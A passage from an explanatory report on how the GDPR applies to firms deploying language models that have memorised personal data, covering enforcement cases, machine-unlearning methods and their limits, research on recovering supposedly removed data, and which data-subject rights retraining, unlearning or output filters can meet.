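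The firm's legal position would still change. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller that erases personal data to notify the recipients of that data, unless this is impossible or involves disproportionate effort. The Board considers that this duty may apply between the developer and a deployer. A developer can easily notify 50 business customers, but it cannot notify people who downloaded the file anonymously. Once the firm receives such a notice, it can no longer claim that it did not know about the breach, and it would have to repeat its legitimate interests assessment taking the breach into account.

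### The Italian case against OpenAI

*Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), issued by Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, was the only final European decision on the launch of ChatGPT, but it no longer stands. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. Among other infringements, the Garante found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began. The Garante did not find that no legal basis could have existed.

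OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it on the first, without examining the others. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes data across borders deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, after the Garante had opened its proceedings but nine months before it decided. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had already ended by then. The court held that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland, because competence depends on the situation when an authority adopts its final decision.

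The day after the ruling, before the court had published its reasons, the Garante could not yet assess whether to appeal, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In June, ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) described the Italian part of the case as closed for now and expected the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements. But *Establish, Then Escape*, a critique of the judgment, argues that the Irish authority may have no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, in which case nobody could sanction it.

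The annulment removes the clearest example of the kind of finding a deployer is supposed to look for. A company that checks OpenAI's record will find a detailed accusation of unlawful training that no court has confirmed or rejected. Noting the case in the assessment would be sensible, but the company cannot treat it as an established infringement.

### Other enforcement against AI companies

Authorities have mostly acted against companies that build models or run their own services. In early 2025, the Garante (2026) restricted two Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data, and the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in force in March 2026. DeepSeek has also released open-weight models. A firm in Milan that runs one on its own server sends no customer data to the two companies, so the restriction on their processing does not obviously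 extend to the firm.

The Irish authority obtained changes without imposing fines. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it resumed almost a year later with more safeguards. X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok after the authority went to the Irish High Court. In July 2026 the Garante fined the US company that runs Character.AI €158,000. The news agency Radiocor reports that the infringements concerned the company's privacy notice, its delays in completing an impact assessment and appointing an EU representative, and its protection of minors.

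None of these actions penalised a deployer solely for personal data in the weights of a third party's model, and there are no known reports of such a penalty.

The US has gone further with deletion, under consumer protection law. Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues, in *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, describe a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decision requiring a company to delete models it had trained on improperly used consumer data. The FTC may be becoming less willing to use this remedy. In March 2026, commissioner Mark Meador said deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", though all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The agency has also set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr. That order did not involve deleting a model, but the FTC set it aside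 partly because it considered it unduly burdensome, according to Krawiec's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegations that they had shared users' data despite their privacy promises. The proposed order forbids them to misrepresent how they collect and disclose personal data (Bloomberg Government, *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection*, 2026). Clarifai, the facial-recognition company that received the data, then deleted about three million photos and the models it had trained on them, although nobody had accused it of wrongdoing (The Next Web, *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, 2026). Clarifai had trained its own models, so it was not a deployer in the firm's position. But the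 case shows that a supplier's breach can lead a recipient to delete a finished model 12 years later.

### Small firms and the risk of laundering data

Small firms can reasonably object that they lack the access and expertise to investigate a model's training. The work is also repetitive. If 10,000 firms each spend five hours checking the same model, they spend 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work, mostly reading the same few documents. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) argues that under the draft scraping guidelines, even a developer's compliance comes closer to "a defensible record of diligence" than to a demonstrable reduction in interference with people's rights. This criticism applies even more to a deployer, which chose none of the sources and can only record what others tell it.

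The case for requiring some check is that a developer could otherwise make unlawful data usable by passing it on. Suppose a developer scrapes addresses, including Anna's, without a legal basis and an authority finds out. If the developer keeps running the model, the breach counts against it. But if the authority had to treat the training as lawful once a newly founded company was using the model, the developer could avoid the consequences by transferring the model to such a company, and Anna's address would still be in the weights. Counting the breach against the second company too removes that incentive.

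This argument justifies much less than a full investigation by every user. A company set up to take over an unlawfully trained model knows where it came from, and a large company that builds a product on one can demand documents. A small firm that uses a model to draft emails could do the useful checks in an hour or two: identify the developer, read its summary of the training data, search for rulings and reported breaches, and keep a dated note of the results. If the developer has published nothing and a comparable model has better documentation, the firm should choose the comparable model. Developers, and perhaps the large download platforms, should do the more detailed checks because they can do them once for everybody.

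Even then, the check can miss a breach that the developer concealed. It also does little to protect Anna if the developer scraped her address lawfully, because the model can reveal it just as easily. The check works best when there are public findings to look up, and a small firm will find very few now that the OpenAI decision has been annulled. A final ruling on one widely used model would probably help such a firm more than further guidance on how to investigate.

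## What machine unlearning does to a model

If an authority orders the developer to erase Anna's address, or Anna asks the firm to erase it, somebody has to change the model or stop using it. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen data had not been in its training set. Researchers call the chosen data the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Anna's forget set would be the 40 pages that give her address. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on the subject published since 2021.

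### Exact and approximate unlearning

The most direct method is to delete the 40 pages from the training set and train a new model from scratch. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the passages, so two such runs on the same text produce different weights.

For this reason, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define success by comparing probabilities. Let *D* be the training set without Anna's pages and *D′* the set with them. Let *M* be the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. The unlearning is exact if, for every set *T* of possible models,

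Pr[*U*(*M*(*D′*)) ∈ *T*] = Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *T*].

The unlearning is then just as likely to produce any given weight file as a training run that never included her pages would be. As with differential privacy, the evidence for this has to come from the procedure, not from the finished weights. But differential privacy is the weaker guarantee because it allows each record a small influence on the model. It has to allow some influence, since otherwise the model couldn't learn anything.

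Approximate unlearning only has to bring the model close to a retrained one. For some simple kinds of model, researchers can prove how close the result is. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all of this work concerns models that classify or predict, and that it does not carry over directly to models that generate text. With language models, approximate unlearning usually means brief extra training, followed by a test of whether the model behaves like a retrained one.

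Editing a fact has a different goal from unlearning. An edit might replace Anna's address with the town hall's, whereas a model trained without her pages would have no fixed answer. Refusal training teaches a model to reply "I don't know" to questions about her, but the address can stay in the weights even when this training succeeds.

### Splitting the training data into shards

Retraining a whole model for every request would be very expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper exact method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training):

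1. The developer divides the training data at random into parts called shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. These models exchange no information during training.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a query, it runs all the models and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.
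5. To remove a record, it deletes the record from its shard and retrains only that shard's model, starting from the last copy saved before the record came in.

The other models never had the record in their training data, so they need no change.

If a developer uses 20 shards, it can remove one record by retraining one model on a twentieth of the data, which takes about 5% of the computation of a full retraining. With 50 slices per shard, the average falls to about 3.4%, because the developer can usually skip some of the slices.

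Anna's address is on 40 pages, and a random division scatters them. A given shard misses one page with probability 19/20 and all 40 with probability (19/20)⁴⁰, or about 13%. For *S* shards and *k* pages, the expected number of affected shards is

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)ᵏ) = 20 × (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) ≈ 17.4.

The developer would have to retrain about 17 of the 20 models, which is 87% of the work of starting again. If a second person with 40 pages asked for removal at the same time, the expected number of models to retrain would rise to 19.7. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only when the number of records removed is less than three times the number of shards, or fewer than 60 records here.

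A developer could avoid the problem by putting all the pages about Anna in one shard, but it would have to find the pages about each person before training. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the records of people who are likely to request deletion. This approach suits a company with customer accounts better than one that scrapes the web.

### Why developers don't train language models this way

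Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classification tasks. With 20 shards, it handled eight deletions from a shopping dataset 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast. The share of images for which the right category was among the top five guesses fell by 19 percentage points, because each model had too few examples to learn from.

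Language models need even more training data, but each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text. The developer would also have to run all 20 to produce every token. If each were as large as the firm's model, together they would take up 320 gigabytes instead of 16. With 50 slices per shard, the developer would also have to keep about 1,000 saved copies, which would take up 16 terabytes. Using fewer shards would ease these problems, but each deletion would require more computation. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this trade-off as the main obstacle to using the method at scale.

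Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can't convert a finished model to SISA, because the data has to be divided before training starts. The firm's model was trained in the ordinary way on the whole dataset, so the developer's only option for exact unlearning is to retrain it without the 40 pages.

Sharding is more practical for fine-tuning. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy to about two points by starting from a model pretrained on public data. The firm could shard its customers' emails in the same way, because it knows which emails belong to whom. It could then remove a customer exactly from the fine-tuning, but Anna's address would still be in the base model.

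### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training for the forget set, so it makes the real next token less probable. If *x* is the text leading up to Anna's address and *y* is the address, the program adjusts the weights to

maximise −log *p*(*y* | *x*), averaged over the forget set.

*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposes unlearning as a way to deal with known privacy risks using little computation. It reports that larger models lost little or none of their general ability, and that removing passages one after another worked better than removing them all at once.

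The trouble is that −log *p* has no upper limit. The program can go on changing the weights long after the model has stopped producing the address, and the same weights also serve ordinary sentences. In results from the MUSE benchmark that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cite, gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's performance on other material. The loss was 18% when the developer added a second term to the objective:

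minimise *L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain).

The retain term might be ordinary training on a sample of other text, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that sample. The number α sets the retain term's weight.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) changes the forget term so that it has a limit. The method, known as NPO, treats each passage in the forget set as an answer that the model should avoid, without specifying a better one. Its loss, which *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) gives in an equivalent form, is

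*L* = (2/β) · log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β), averaged over the forget set,

where *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave to the passage and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Compared with gradient ascent, each step is multiplied by 2*r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where *r* = *p*/*p*₀. With β = 1, the factor is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the address has become a hundred times less probable. The pressure on the weights fades as the method succeeds, which makes a collapse less likely.

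### Changing internal representations

Between the prompt and the output, each layer of a model calculates a list of numbers for every token, called a representation. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes these lists directly. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes how the method pushes representations of the forget set towards a random direction while keeping those of the retain set near their original values. If *h* is a representation in the changed model, *h*₀ the original one, *u* a random direction and *c* a fixed number, the objective is to

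minimise ‖*h*(forget) − *c·u*‖² + α‖*h*(retain) − *h*₀(retain)‖².

Later layers then receive something close to noise when the prompt concerns Anna, so they have little information for calculating her address. But the model's odd behaviour on such prompts can reveal that her data was removed.

### The text that a method needs

All of these methods need examples of what the model should no longer produce, and most also need a sample of other text to limit the damage. The developer can search its training set for the 40 pages, but the firm doesn't have that set. Anna could instead give the firm her address, and the firm could write its own sentences containing it. The firm would then have to collect her address in readable form to make the model less likely to reveal it.

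A few sentences in the forget set might not be enough. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) argues that the set should also contain different ways of expressing the same information, because a model may still answer a rephrased question after unlearning. Anna's address probably appears in varied wording, so the firm should test prompts that it did not use in the unlearning. It should also test the addresses of people with similar names, since the method might have damaged those too.

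### How researchers measure success

To avoid retraining a large model for each experiment, researchers usually fine-tune an existing one on a small dataset. They then make the model unlearn part of that dataset and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, created 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. The usual tests try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of this material from a model, then check how it answers questions about the authors targeted for removal, the other fictitious authors, real authors and general facts. None of the methods Maini and colleagues tried was effective.

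*MUSE* (2024) uses longer texts, namely BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Among other things, it tests whether a model continues a passage word for word, answers questions about the contents, reveals that the passage was in its training set, and keeps its other abilities. The questions have short answers copied from the text and should not be answerable from common knowledge.

Unlearning methods have improved since 2024. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) compares several of them on Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size as the firm's model. The table gives the results for removing 10% of the TOFU data, where 100 is the best possible score.

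| Method | Forgetting | Remaining abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 1.9 | 54.4 |
| NPO with a retain term | 57.5 | 65.5 |
| The best refusal training | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| Attention smoothing | 77.0 | 71.8 |

Attention smoothing, the new method, evens out how strongly earlier tokens influence the next one. Refusal training beats NPO in both columns, but teaching a model to refuse does not necessarily remove any information from it, so readers should be cautious about such scores.

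Prompting is an even simpler method that can also score well, and it leaves the weights unchanged. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested prompts that told a model to behave as if it lacked hazardous knowledge. On chemistry questions, the prompts suppressed correct answers 10% better than RMU, though they did worse in other subjects.

In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (November 2026), Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh tested eleven unlearning methods on the TOFU benchmark, with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and on the MUSE benchmark, with models of 7 billion. They judged each method by how well the model forgot, what other knowledge it kept, whether outsiders could tell what had been removed, and whether the provider could show evidence of deletion. No method met all four criteria. In their main comparison on TOFU, ten methods damaged the model's other knowledge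 too much, and the eleventh kept that knowledge but let outsiders detect the deletion.

The models in these benchmarks learned the forget set during a recent round of fine-tuning, whereas Anna's pages were among the trillions of tokens in the original training data. A method that removes what a model learned most recently might work less well on an address it learned much earlier.

### Recovering private details from token probabilities

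Researchers usually test an unlearned model by asking it questions and scoring its answers. Someone with the weights can also examine the probabilities the model computes when it produces those answers. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) did so for personal details in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a social insurance number and a Canadian postcode. They trained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to memorise every profile, then applied five unlearning methods to selected details.

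After one version of gradient ascent, the 7-billion-parameter model gave nonsense when the team asked for the removed postcodes, and appeared to have lost them completely. But the team recovered about 97% of the postcodes, measured by matching characters, from the model's token probabilities. Gradient ascent had made the correct characters so improbable that they stood out. Models retrained without these details showed no such pattern.

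Refusal training also left much of the information in the model. When the team asked directly for years of birth, the error score was 82%, but it fell to 3% when they excluded refusals and let the model choose only among possible years. Simple recovery worked much less well against NPO, though the team's guesses were still closer to the true postcodes than random guesses were.

The 97% figure comes from only five people's postcodes, which the models had memorised perfectly beforehand. Data memorised less well might be harder to recover. Even so, the experiment undermines any claim that an address has left the weights just because the model no longer outputs it.

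### Recovery after further training

Information can also return when somebody trains the model a little more. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 public models that other researchers had unlearned on the 10% version of TOFU, using eight methods. They looked for signs of the removed authors in the models' intermediate calculations when the answers did not mention them. On a scale where 0 corresponds to a retrained model and 1 to the original, the median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models showed more signs of the removed authors than a retrained model did.

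The team then briefly trained a selection of these models on some of the removed authors and tested the models on other removed authors, who were not in the new training data. They did the same with a retrained model to separate recovered knowledge from better guessing.

Results depended heavily on how the original researchers had set up the unlearning, so the name of a method is poor evidence of what a developer achieved with it. When gradient ascent was combined with a retain term, models recovered 80% of the missing answers in some configurations and only 2.5% in others. For RMU, the corresponding figures were 69.5% and zero. The models that resisted recovery were those in which a separate test of the internal calculations had found the deepest deletion.

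Training directly for a good result on the team's own measure did not help either. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that came back rose from 28% to 39%. The training had made the information harder to detect with that measure. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also finds, in tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, that models with more residual knowledge are easier to attack.

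A deployer could cause such a recovery by accident. Bogen and colleagues mention research in which further training on harmless, unrelated material restored hazardous knowledge that someone had tried to remove. Repeating the leak tests after fine-tuning would therefore be sensible, even though the firm's customer emails are unlikely to include other people from the developer's forget set.

### Recovery at lower precision

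Many deployers shrink a model before using it. Quantisation does this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. At four bits per weight, the firm's 16-gigabyte file would take up about 4 gigabytes.

Zhang and colleagues found that quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to lower precision, can undo unlearning. They tested two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), on the MUSE benchmark. When the methods included a retain term, which helps preserve the model's other knowledge, models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget at full precision and 83% after quantisation to four bits. In one case involving the Harry Potter books, this share rose from 13% to 89%.

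Their explanation is that developers change the weights as little as possible in order to preserve the model's other abilities. In a simple form of quantisation, the distance between permitted values is

Δ = max|*w*| / 2^(*N*−1),

where *N* is the number of bits and max|*w*| is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign. If the largest weight is 0.08, four-bit values are 0.01 apart. A weight that unlearning had moved from 0.0312 to 0.0309 would round to 0.03 either way, so the change would disappear. At eight bits the values are only 0.000625 apart, and these two weights would remain different.

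Larger changes to the weights can survive rounding, but they may also harm the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to limit the harm by changing only the parts most closely connected to the forget set, and found the results very sensitive to the settings. A newer method, described in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), does better. After four-bit quantisation, the score for word-for-word memorisation of the Harry Potter books was 0.87 out of 100, slightly lower than before. On news articles, that score rose from about 1 to 5.79, and the score for knowledge of their contents rose from about 19 to 29.

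Hu and colleagues found that quantisation alone recovered few personal details. The risk evidently varies with the method and the data. Developers should therefore test the compressed versions that deployers will run, since a good result at full precision may not apply to them.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Even exact retraining does not protect the removed data from someone who has kept the old model. Differences between the old and new models' predictions give clues about what the developer removed. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models on MUSE, then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 10% of the data. For each removed passage, they supplied the first half and tried to recover the second half exactly.

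| Models available to the attacker | Phi-1.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Original model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

Having both models more than doubled the success rate for Phi-1.5, the smaller model, but added only about five percentage points for Llama 2. The retrained models alone revealed almost nothing, so the risk comes from the old copy, and the experiment is no evidence that retraining leaves data in the new weights.

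The provider of a hosted model can take the old version offline, although an attacker may have saved some of its predictions. If an open-weight developer publishes a new version without Anna's pages, anyone who has the old version can compare the two, and her address may become easier to extract than before she asked for its removal. The developer can delete its own copy of the old version but has no control over copies held by others.

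### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Bogen and colleagues, who are computer scientists and legal scholars, argue that "unlearning" covers two different aims: removing the influence of particular training data from the weights, and stopping a model or system from producing certain outputs. Achieving one does not achieve the other, and they consider most unlearning methods for generative AI to be output suppression.

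Suppression can even require the operator to hold the data. To block Anna's address, an output filter may need its own record of it.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that removing personal data from the training set cannot guarantee private outputs. Even after the developer deletes the 40 pages and retrains, the model could repeat Anna's address from a customer's message or infer something private about her, such as an illness, from details in a prompt.

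Deciding what to remove is also hard. A request to delete pictures of a person might cover only portraits, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. Choosing Anna's forget set is similarly hard if a page lists everyone on her street. A deletion broad enough to be sure of removing her information would also remove other people's.

Tiwary and colleagues' own system, which illustrates the distinction, adds two steps to existing methods. Where the evidence of deletion is weak, it first trains the unlearned model further, aiming to make each token of the forgotten text about 400 times less probable on average than in the original model. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. With all eleven methods, the system matched a retrained model on concealing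 the deletion and providing evidence of it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, average scores for forgetting and for keeping other knowledge rose from about 0.75 to 0.90, among the best results so far at that size.

But the system works only if the provider keeps the original weights and runs them for every answer. It may protect Anna from users of a hosted chatbot, whereas an open-weight developer would have to publish the original model, which contains her address. The "evidence of deletion" concerns the difference between two models, so it can't show that her address has left a system that still includes the original.

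### The case for approximate methods

Supporters of approximate unlearning can reply that exact removal is the wrong standard for a single address. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens because of 40 pages would be extremely expensive, and Anna mainly needs to know that nobody can obtain her address. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* argues that unlearning can protect data better in practice than cleaning the training data or changing how the model selects its outputs, provided developers know in advance which data attackers could extract.

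Personal details may also be easier to remove than general knowledge. Hu and colleagues point out that one person's insurance number reveals nothing about another's, while knowledge of how to carry out a cyberattack overlaps with ordinary computer security. In principle, a developer could remove one person's address without harming much else. In their experiments, however, the settings most resistant to recovery often harmed the model. This trade-off is not inevitable, since Song and colleagues' resistant version of gradient ascent kept more of the model's general ability than the version that failed.

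Bogen and colleagues accept part of this reply. They don't expect the technology to improve much soon, and they advise policymakers to ask for reasonable best efforts, defined separately for removal and suppression. They think people often care more about outputs than about weights. That is more convincing for a hosted model, where the provider controls every answer, than for a downloadable model that others can examine and retrain.

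The best current configurations make recovery much harder, and a developer that can't retrain would be right to use them. However, while Song and colleagues could predict fairly well how quickly a model as a whole would recover its lost knowledge, their predictions about which facts would return were hardly better than chance. A developer could therefore show that its method nearly always works and still be unable to assure Anna that it had worked for her address.

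## Which legal duties retraining, unlearning and filters can meet

If the weights contain Anna's address and the firm is a controller for it, then as well as asking for erasure, she can ask what the firm holds, have errors corrected and object to the processing. The ICO expects controllers to be able to answer such requests about both the training set and a trained model that contains personal data. The table shows how far the available measures would meet these requests.

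| Right | Retraining without the data | Approximate unlearning | Output filter | Replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Rectification (Article 16) | Helps if the error came from the training text | May make the error rarer | Can keep the error out of replies | Works if the new model doesn't repeat the error |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Complete in the new weights | Possible, but hard to prove | Leaves the data in the weights | Complete for the firm, if the new model lacks the data |
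| Objection (Article 21) | Ends the processing once the old weights are gone | Possible, but hard to prove | Limits harm, but storage continues | Ends the processing, on the same condition |

Only the developer can retrain the model, because the firm has no training set. The firm can try unlearning, add a filter or switch to another model. A customer of a hosted model can filter the replies it sends out or change providers, but it cannot alter the weights.

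### Finding out what a model holds

Under Article 15, the firm must tell Anna whether it processes personal data about her and, if so, give her a copy. It must also explain why it has the data, who receives it, how long it will keep it and what it knows about the source. A model need not hold a fact as a separate record that anyone can look up (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Disclosure*), so the firm has to test whether the model holds it.

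The CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), the most detailed official advice, recommends that developers of generative models prepare prompts for checking whether a model has retained data about a particular person. A developer that still has its training data can first search it for the person, then test whether the model memorised the data found. The developer can also ask the person for prompts that she believes reveal her data. If the tests reveal her data, the reply should include examples of the outputs. If they reveal nothing but the developer cannot rule out memorisation, it should tell her so.

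The firm would have to ask Anna for her address, and it may use what she sends only to handle her request. It can then test the weights for that address. In a useful reply, the firm might tell Anna that the model produces her address about once in 1,000 attempts, name the developer as the source, and say when it plans to change models.

The firm should be careful about who is asking, because it has no customer account to check Anna's identity against. A stalker could send an access request in her name to get the firm to extract her address. The risk is much smaller if the applicant has to supply the address and the firm only confirms whether the model produces it.

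Anna may also want to know which web pages the address came from. In the 2024 version of *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, CNIL told developers who scrape the web to keep the URL of every page. The 2026 version drops this requirement, so a developer may be able to give her only a general list of its sources.

### Controllers that cannot identify the person

Under Article 11, controllers that don't need to know whose data they hold don't have to keep or collect extra information just to answer requests. If a controller can show that it cannot identify a person, that person's rights to access, rectification and erasure do not apply unless she provides enough information to be identified.

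The CNIL thinks a model's controller will often be able to show this, because with current methods it usually cannot find everything a model has memorised about a person without that person's help. In *Models in the dark*, Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) call this reasoning understandable but warn that a broad reading would give controllers "a dangerous loophole". The ICO wants controllers to assess each case separately and to offer people an easy way to send more information.

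Anna can overcome Article 11 by sending her name, her address and a prompt that works. The firm could not then credibly claim that it cannot identify her. But she has to find the prompt herself, which many people could not do. With an open-weight model, she could at least ask someone with the right skills to test the same download. With a hosted model, the provider's filters might hide the address from her while it remained in the weights.

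Graßhoff and colleagues also note that testing a model for one person's data can expose someone else's. A prompt with Anna's surname and street might produce a neighbour's address. The firm should therefore use narrow prompts and delete the test outputs once it has replied.

### Rectification and the Norwegian complaint

*Effective implementation of data subjects' rights* (Shrishak, 2025), a report that the EDPB commissioned but does not necessarily endorse, treats rectification as erasure followed by the addition of new data. That works for a wrong birthday in a training set, but less well when a model generates false information that was not in the training set.

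In March 2025, noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT who he was. The chatbot falsely replied that he had killed two of his sons and tried to kill a third, and it included correct details such as his home town and the number of his children. Relying on the GDPR's accuracy principle, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stopped producing such results. Under the one-stop-shop rule, the Irish authority would normally lead a case against OpenAI.

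Erasure would be a poor remedy for this man. Presumably no page in the training set called him a murderer, so OpenAI would have none to delete. It could remove every page that mentioned him and retrain, but the new model might still generate a false answer when someone typed his name. He needs the model to give a true answer or none. According to noyb, ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI let it search the web for information about people, although the false information might still be in the model. The search feature changed ChatGPT's output without correcting any weights.

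A controller can refuse erasure if it has an overriding legitimate interest in continuing to process the data, but the ICO notes that this exemption does not apply to rectification if the person has evidence that the data is wrong. For both rights, the CNIL weighs the cost of a correction against the harm. It gives a false accusation of a crime as an example of harm that may lead someone to object, so the Norwegian man would have a strong case under either regulator's approach.

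Rectification could make Anna's position worse. If she moved house, the address in the weights would be out of date, and correcting it the way Shrishak describes would mean training the model to give strangers her new address.

### When a controller can refuse to erase

Anna has a right to erasure only if one of the grounds in Article 17 applies. The most likely grounds are that the firm processes her address unlawfully, that it no longer needs the address for its purpose, or that she has successfully objected. Exceptions to the right include freedom of expression and information, and the defence of legal claims.

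Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, cited by Graßhoff and colleagues, argue that Article 17 supports a person's request for full retraining because no other current method has a proven guarantee. The CNIL disagrees, and says that whether a controller has to comply depends on how sensitive the data is, what harm disclosure could do, and how much money, computing and staff the remedy would require.

In its first example, a large language model correctly tells users the roles of certain public figures, and one of them asks to be erased. The developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is so expensive. In the second, a model for insurers reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim when someone asks certain questions, and the controller must in principle propose a solution. Anna's request is closer to the second example, since she is a private person and the public gains little from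 knowing where she lives.

Developers told the ICO that retraining a model to remove someone's influence was impractical or technically infeasible. They preferred to handle rectification and erasure in the application, mainly with output filters. Civil society groups replied that a developer that cannot uphold people's rights is acting unlawfully and must retrain on compliant data. The ICO had asked for practical solutions but received no clear and verifiable evidence of any from the industry. It warned that an organisation with no effective tools for answering requests may be processing data unlawfully, depending on the legal basis.

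The cost per request of retraining a model to remove personal data depends on how many requests each run covers. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens requires about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and costs $2 an hour, one run costs roughly $1 million, which is a lot to spend on removing one address. But a developer that handled 1,000 requests in one run would spend about $1,000 on each, and almost nothing extra if it was about to train a new version anyway.

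The CNIL allows periodic retraining for this reason. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if the request is complex. A developer that retrains every six months would miss the extended three-month limit for about half of all requests, even if training took no time. The CNIL suggests using filters until the model is retrained.

The cost of retraining is a weak excuse for the firm, because it can instead delete the 16-gigabyte model file and download another model. Switching might take a day, including testing. The new model may also contain Anna's address, since its developer probably scraped many of the same websites, but the firm can check for this before it switches.

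A duty to switch models after every request would still go too far. Most large language models probably hold data about someone, so a firm that received a request every month could have to change models every month. An authority could reasonably accept a filter and a planned update if Anna merely dislikes having her address in the file. If she were hiding from a violent former partner, the authority would be right to expect the firm to replace the model at once.

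### The legal value of unlearning

The EDPB lists unlearning among the measures that may help a controller pass the legitimate interests test. A developer could let people report memorised data, with steps to reproduce it, and then assess which unlearning techniques might help. For deployed models, the EDPB also mentions techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training. It distinguishes these voluntary safeguards from what the GDPR already requires, and it does not say that unlearning satisfies a request for erasure. A developer that unlearns Anna's address may therefore strengthen its case for keeping the model without meeting its erasure duty under Article 17.

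There is a good argument that approximate unlearning can be enough for erasure. If unlearning makes it insignificantly likely that anyone could extract Anna's address, the weights no longer contain it in the legal sense, even if they differ from those of a retrained model. The law would then require the same result for erasure as for anonymity. If it instead required a perfect match with a retrained model, a developer that erases data would face a stricter test than one that claims its model never memorised it.

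The argument is sound, but the developer has to prove that unlearning worked. Shrishak concluded in March 2024 that approximate methods lack strong guarantees. Many researchers test them with membership inference, which he considers unreliable because the attack fails against a well-built model whether or not unlearning has worked. Comparing weights is inconclusive too, since two models trained on entirely different data can end up with similar weights. In more recent experiments, researchers recovered supposedly removed details from token probabilities, which gives authorities further reason to ask for evidence about the specific person.

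Unlearning can also harm other people. Graßhoff and colleagues point out that it may reduce a model's accuracy or affect some groups more than others, which could conflict with the GDPR's principles of accuracy and fairness. The AI Act adds an accuracy requirement for high-risk systems. It is unclear how much damage to a model would justify refusing a request.

### The legal value of filters

The ICO warns that output filters may not be enough, because they do not remove the data from the model. The CNIL's 2024 text relied on retraining and did not offer output filters as an alternative, but the 2026 version recommends filters when retraining would be disproportionate, provided the controller shows that they are effective and that nobody can circumvent them.

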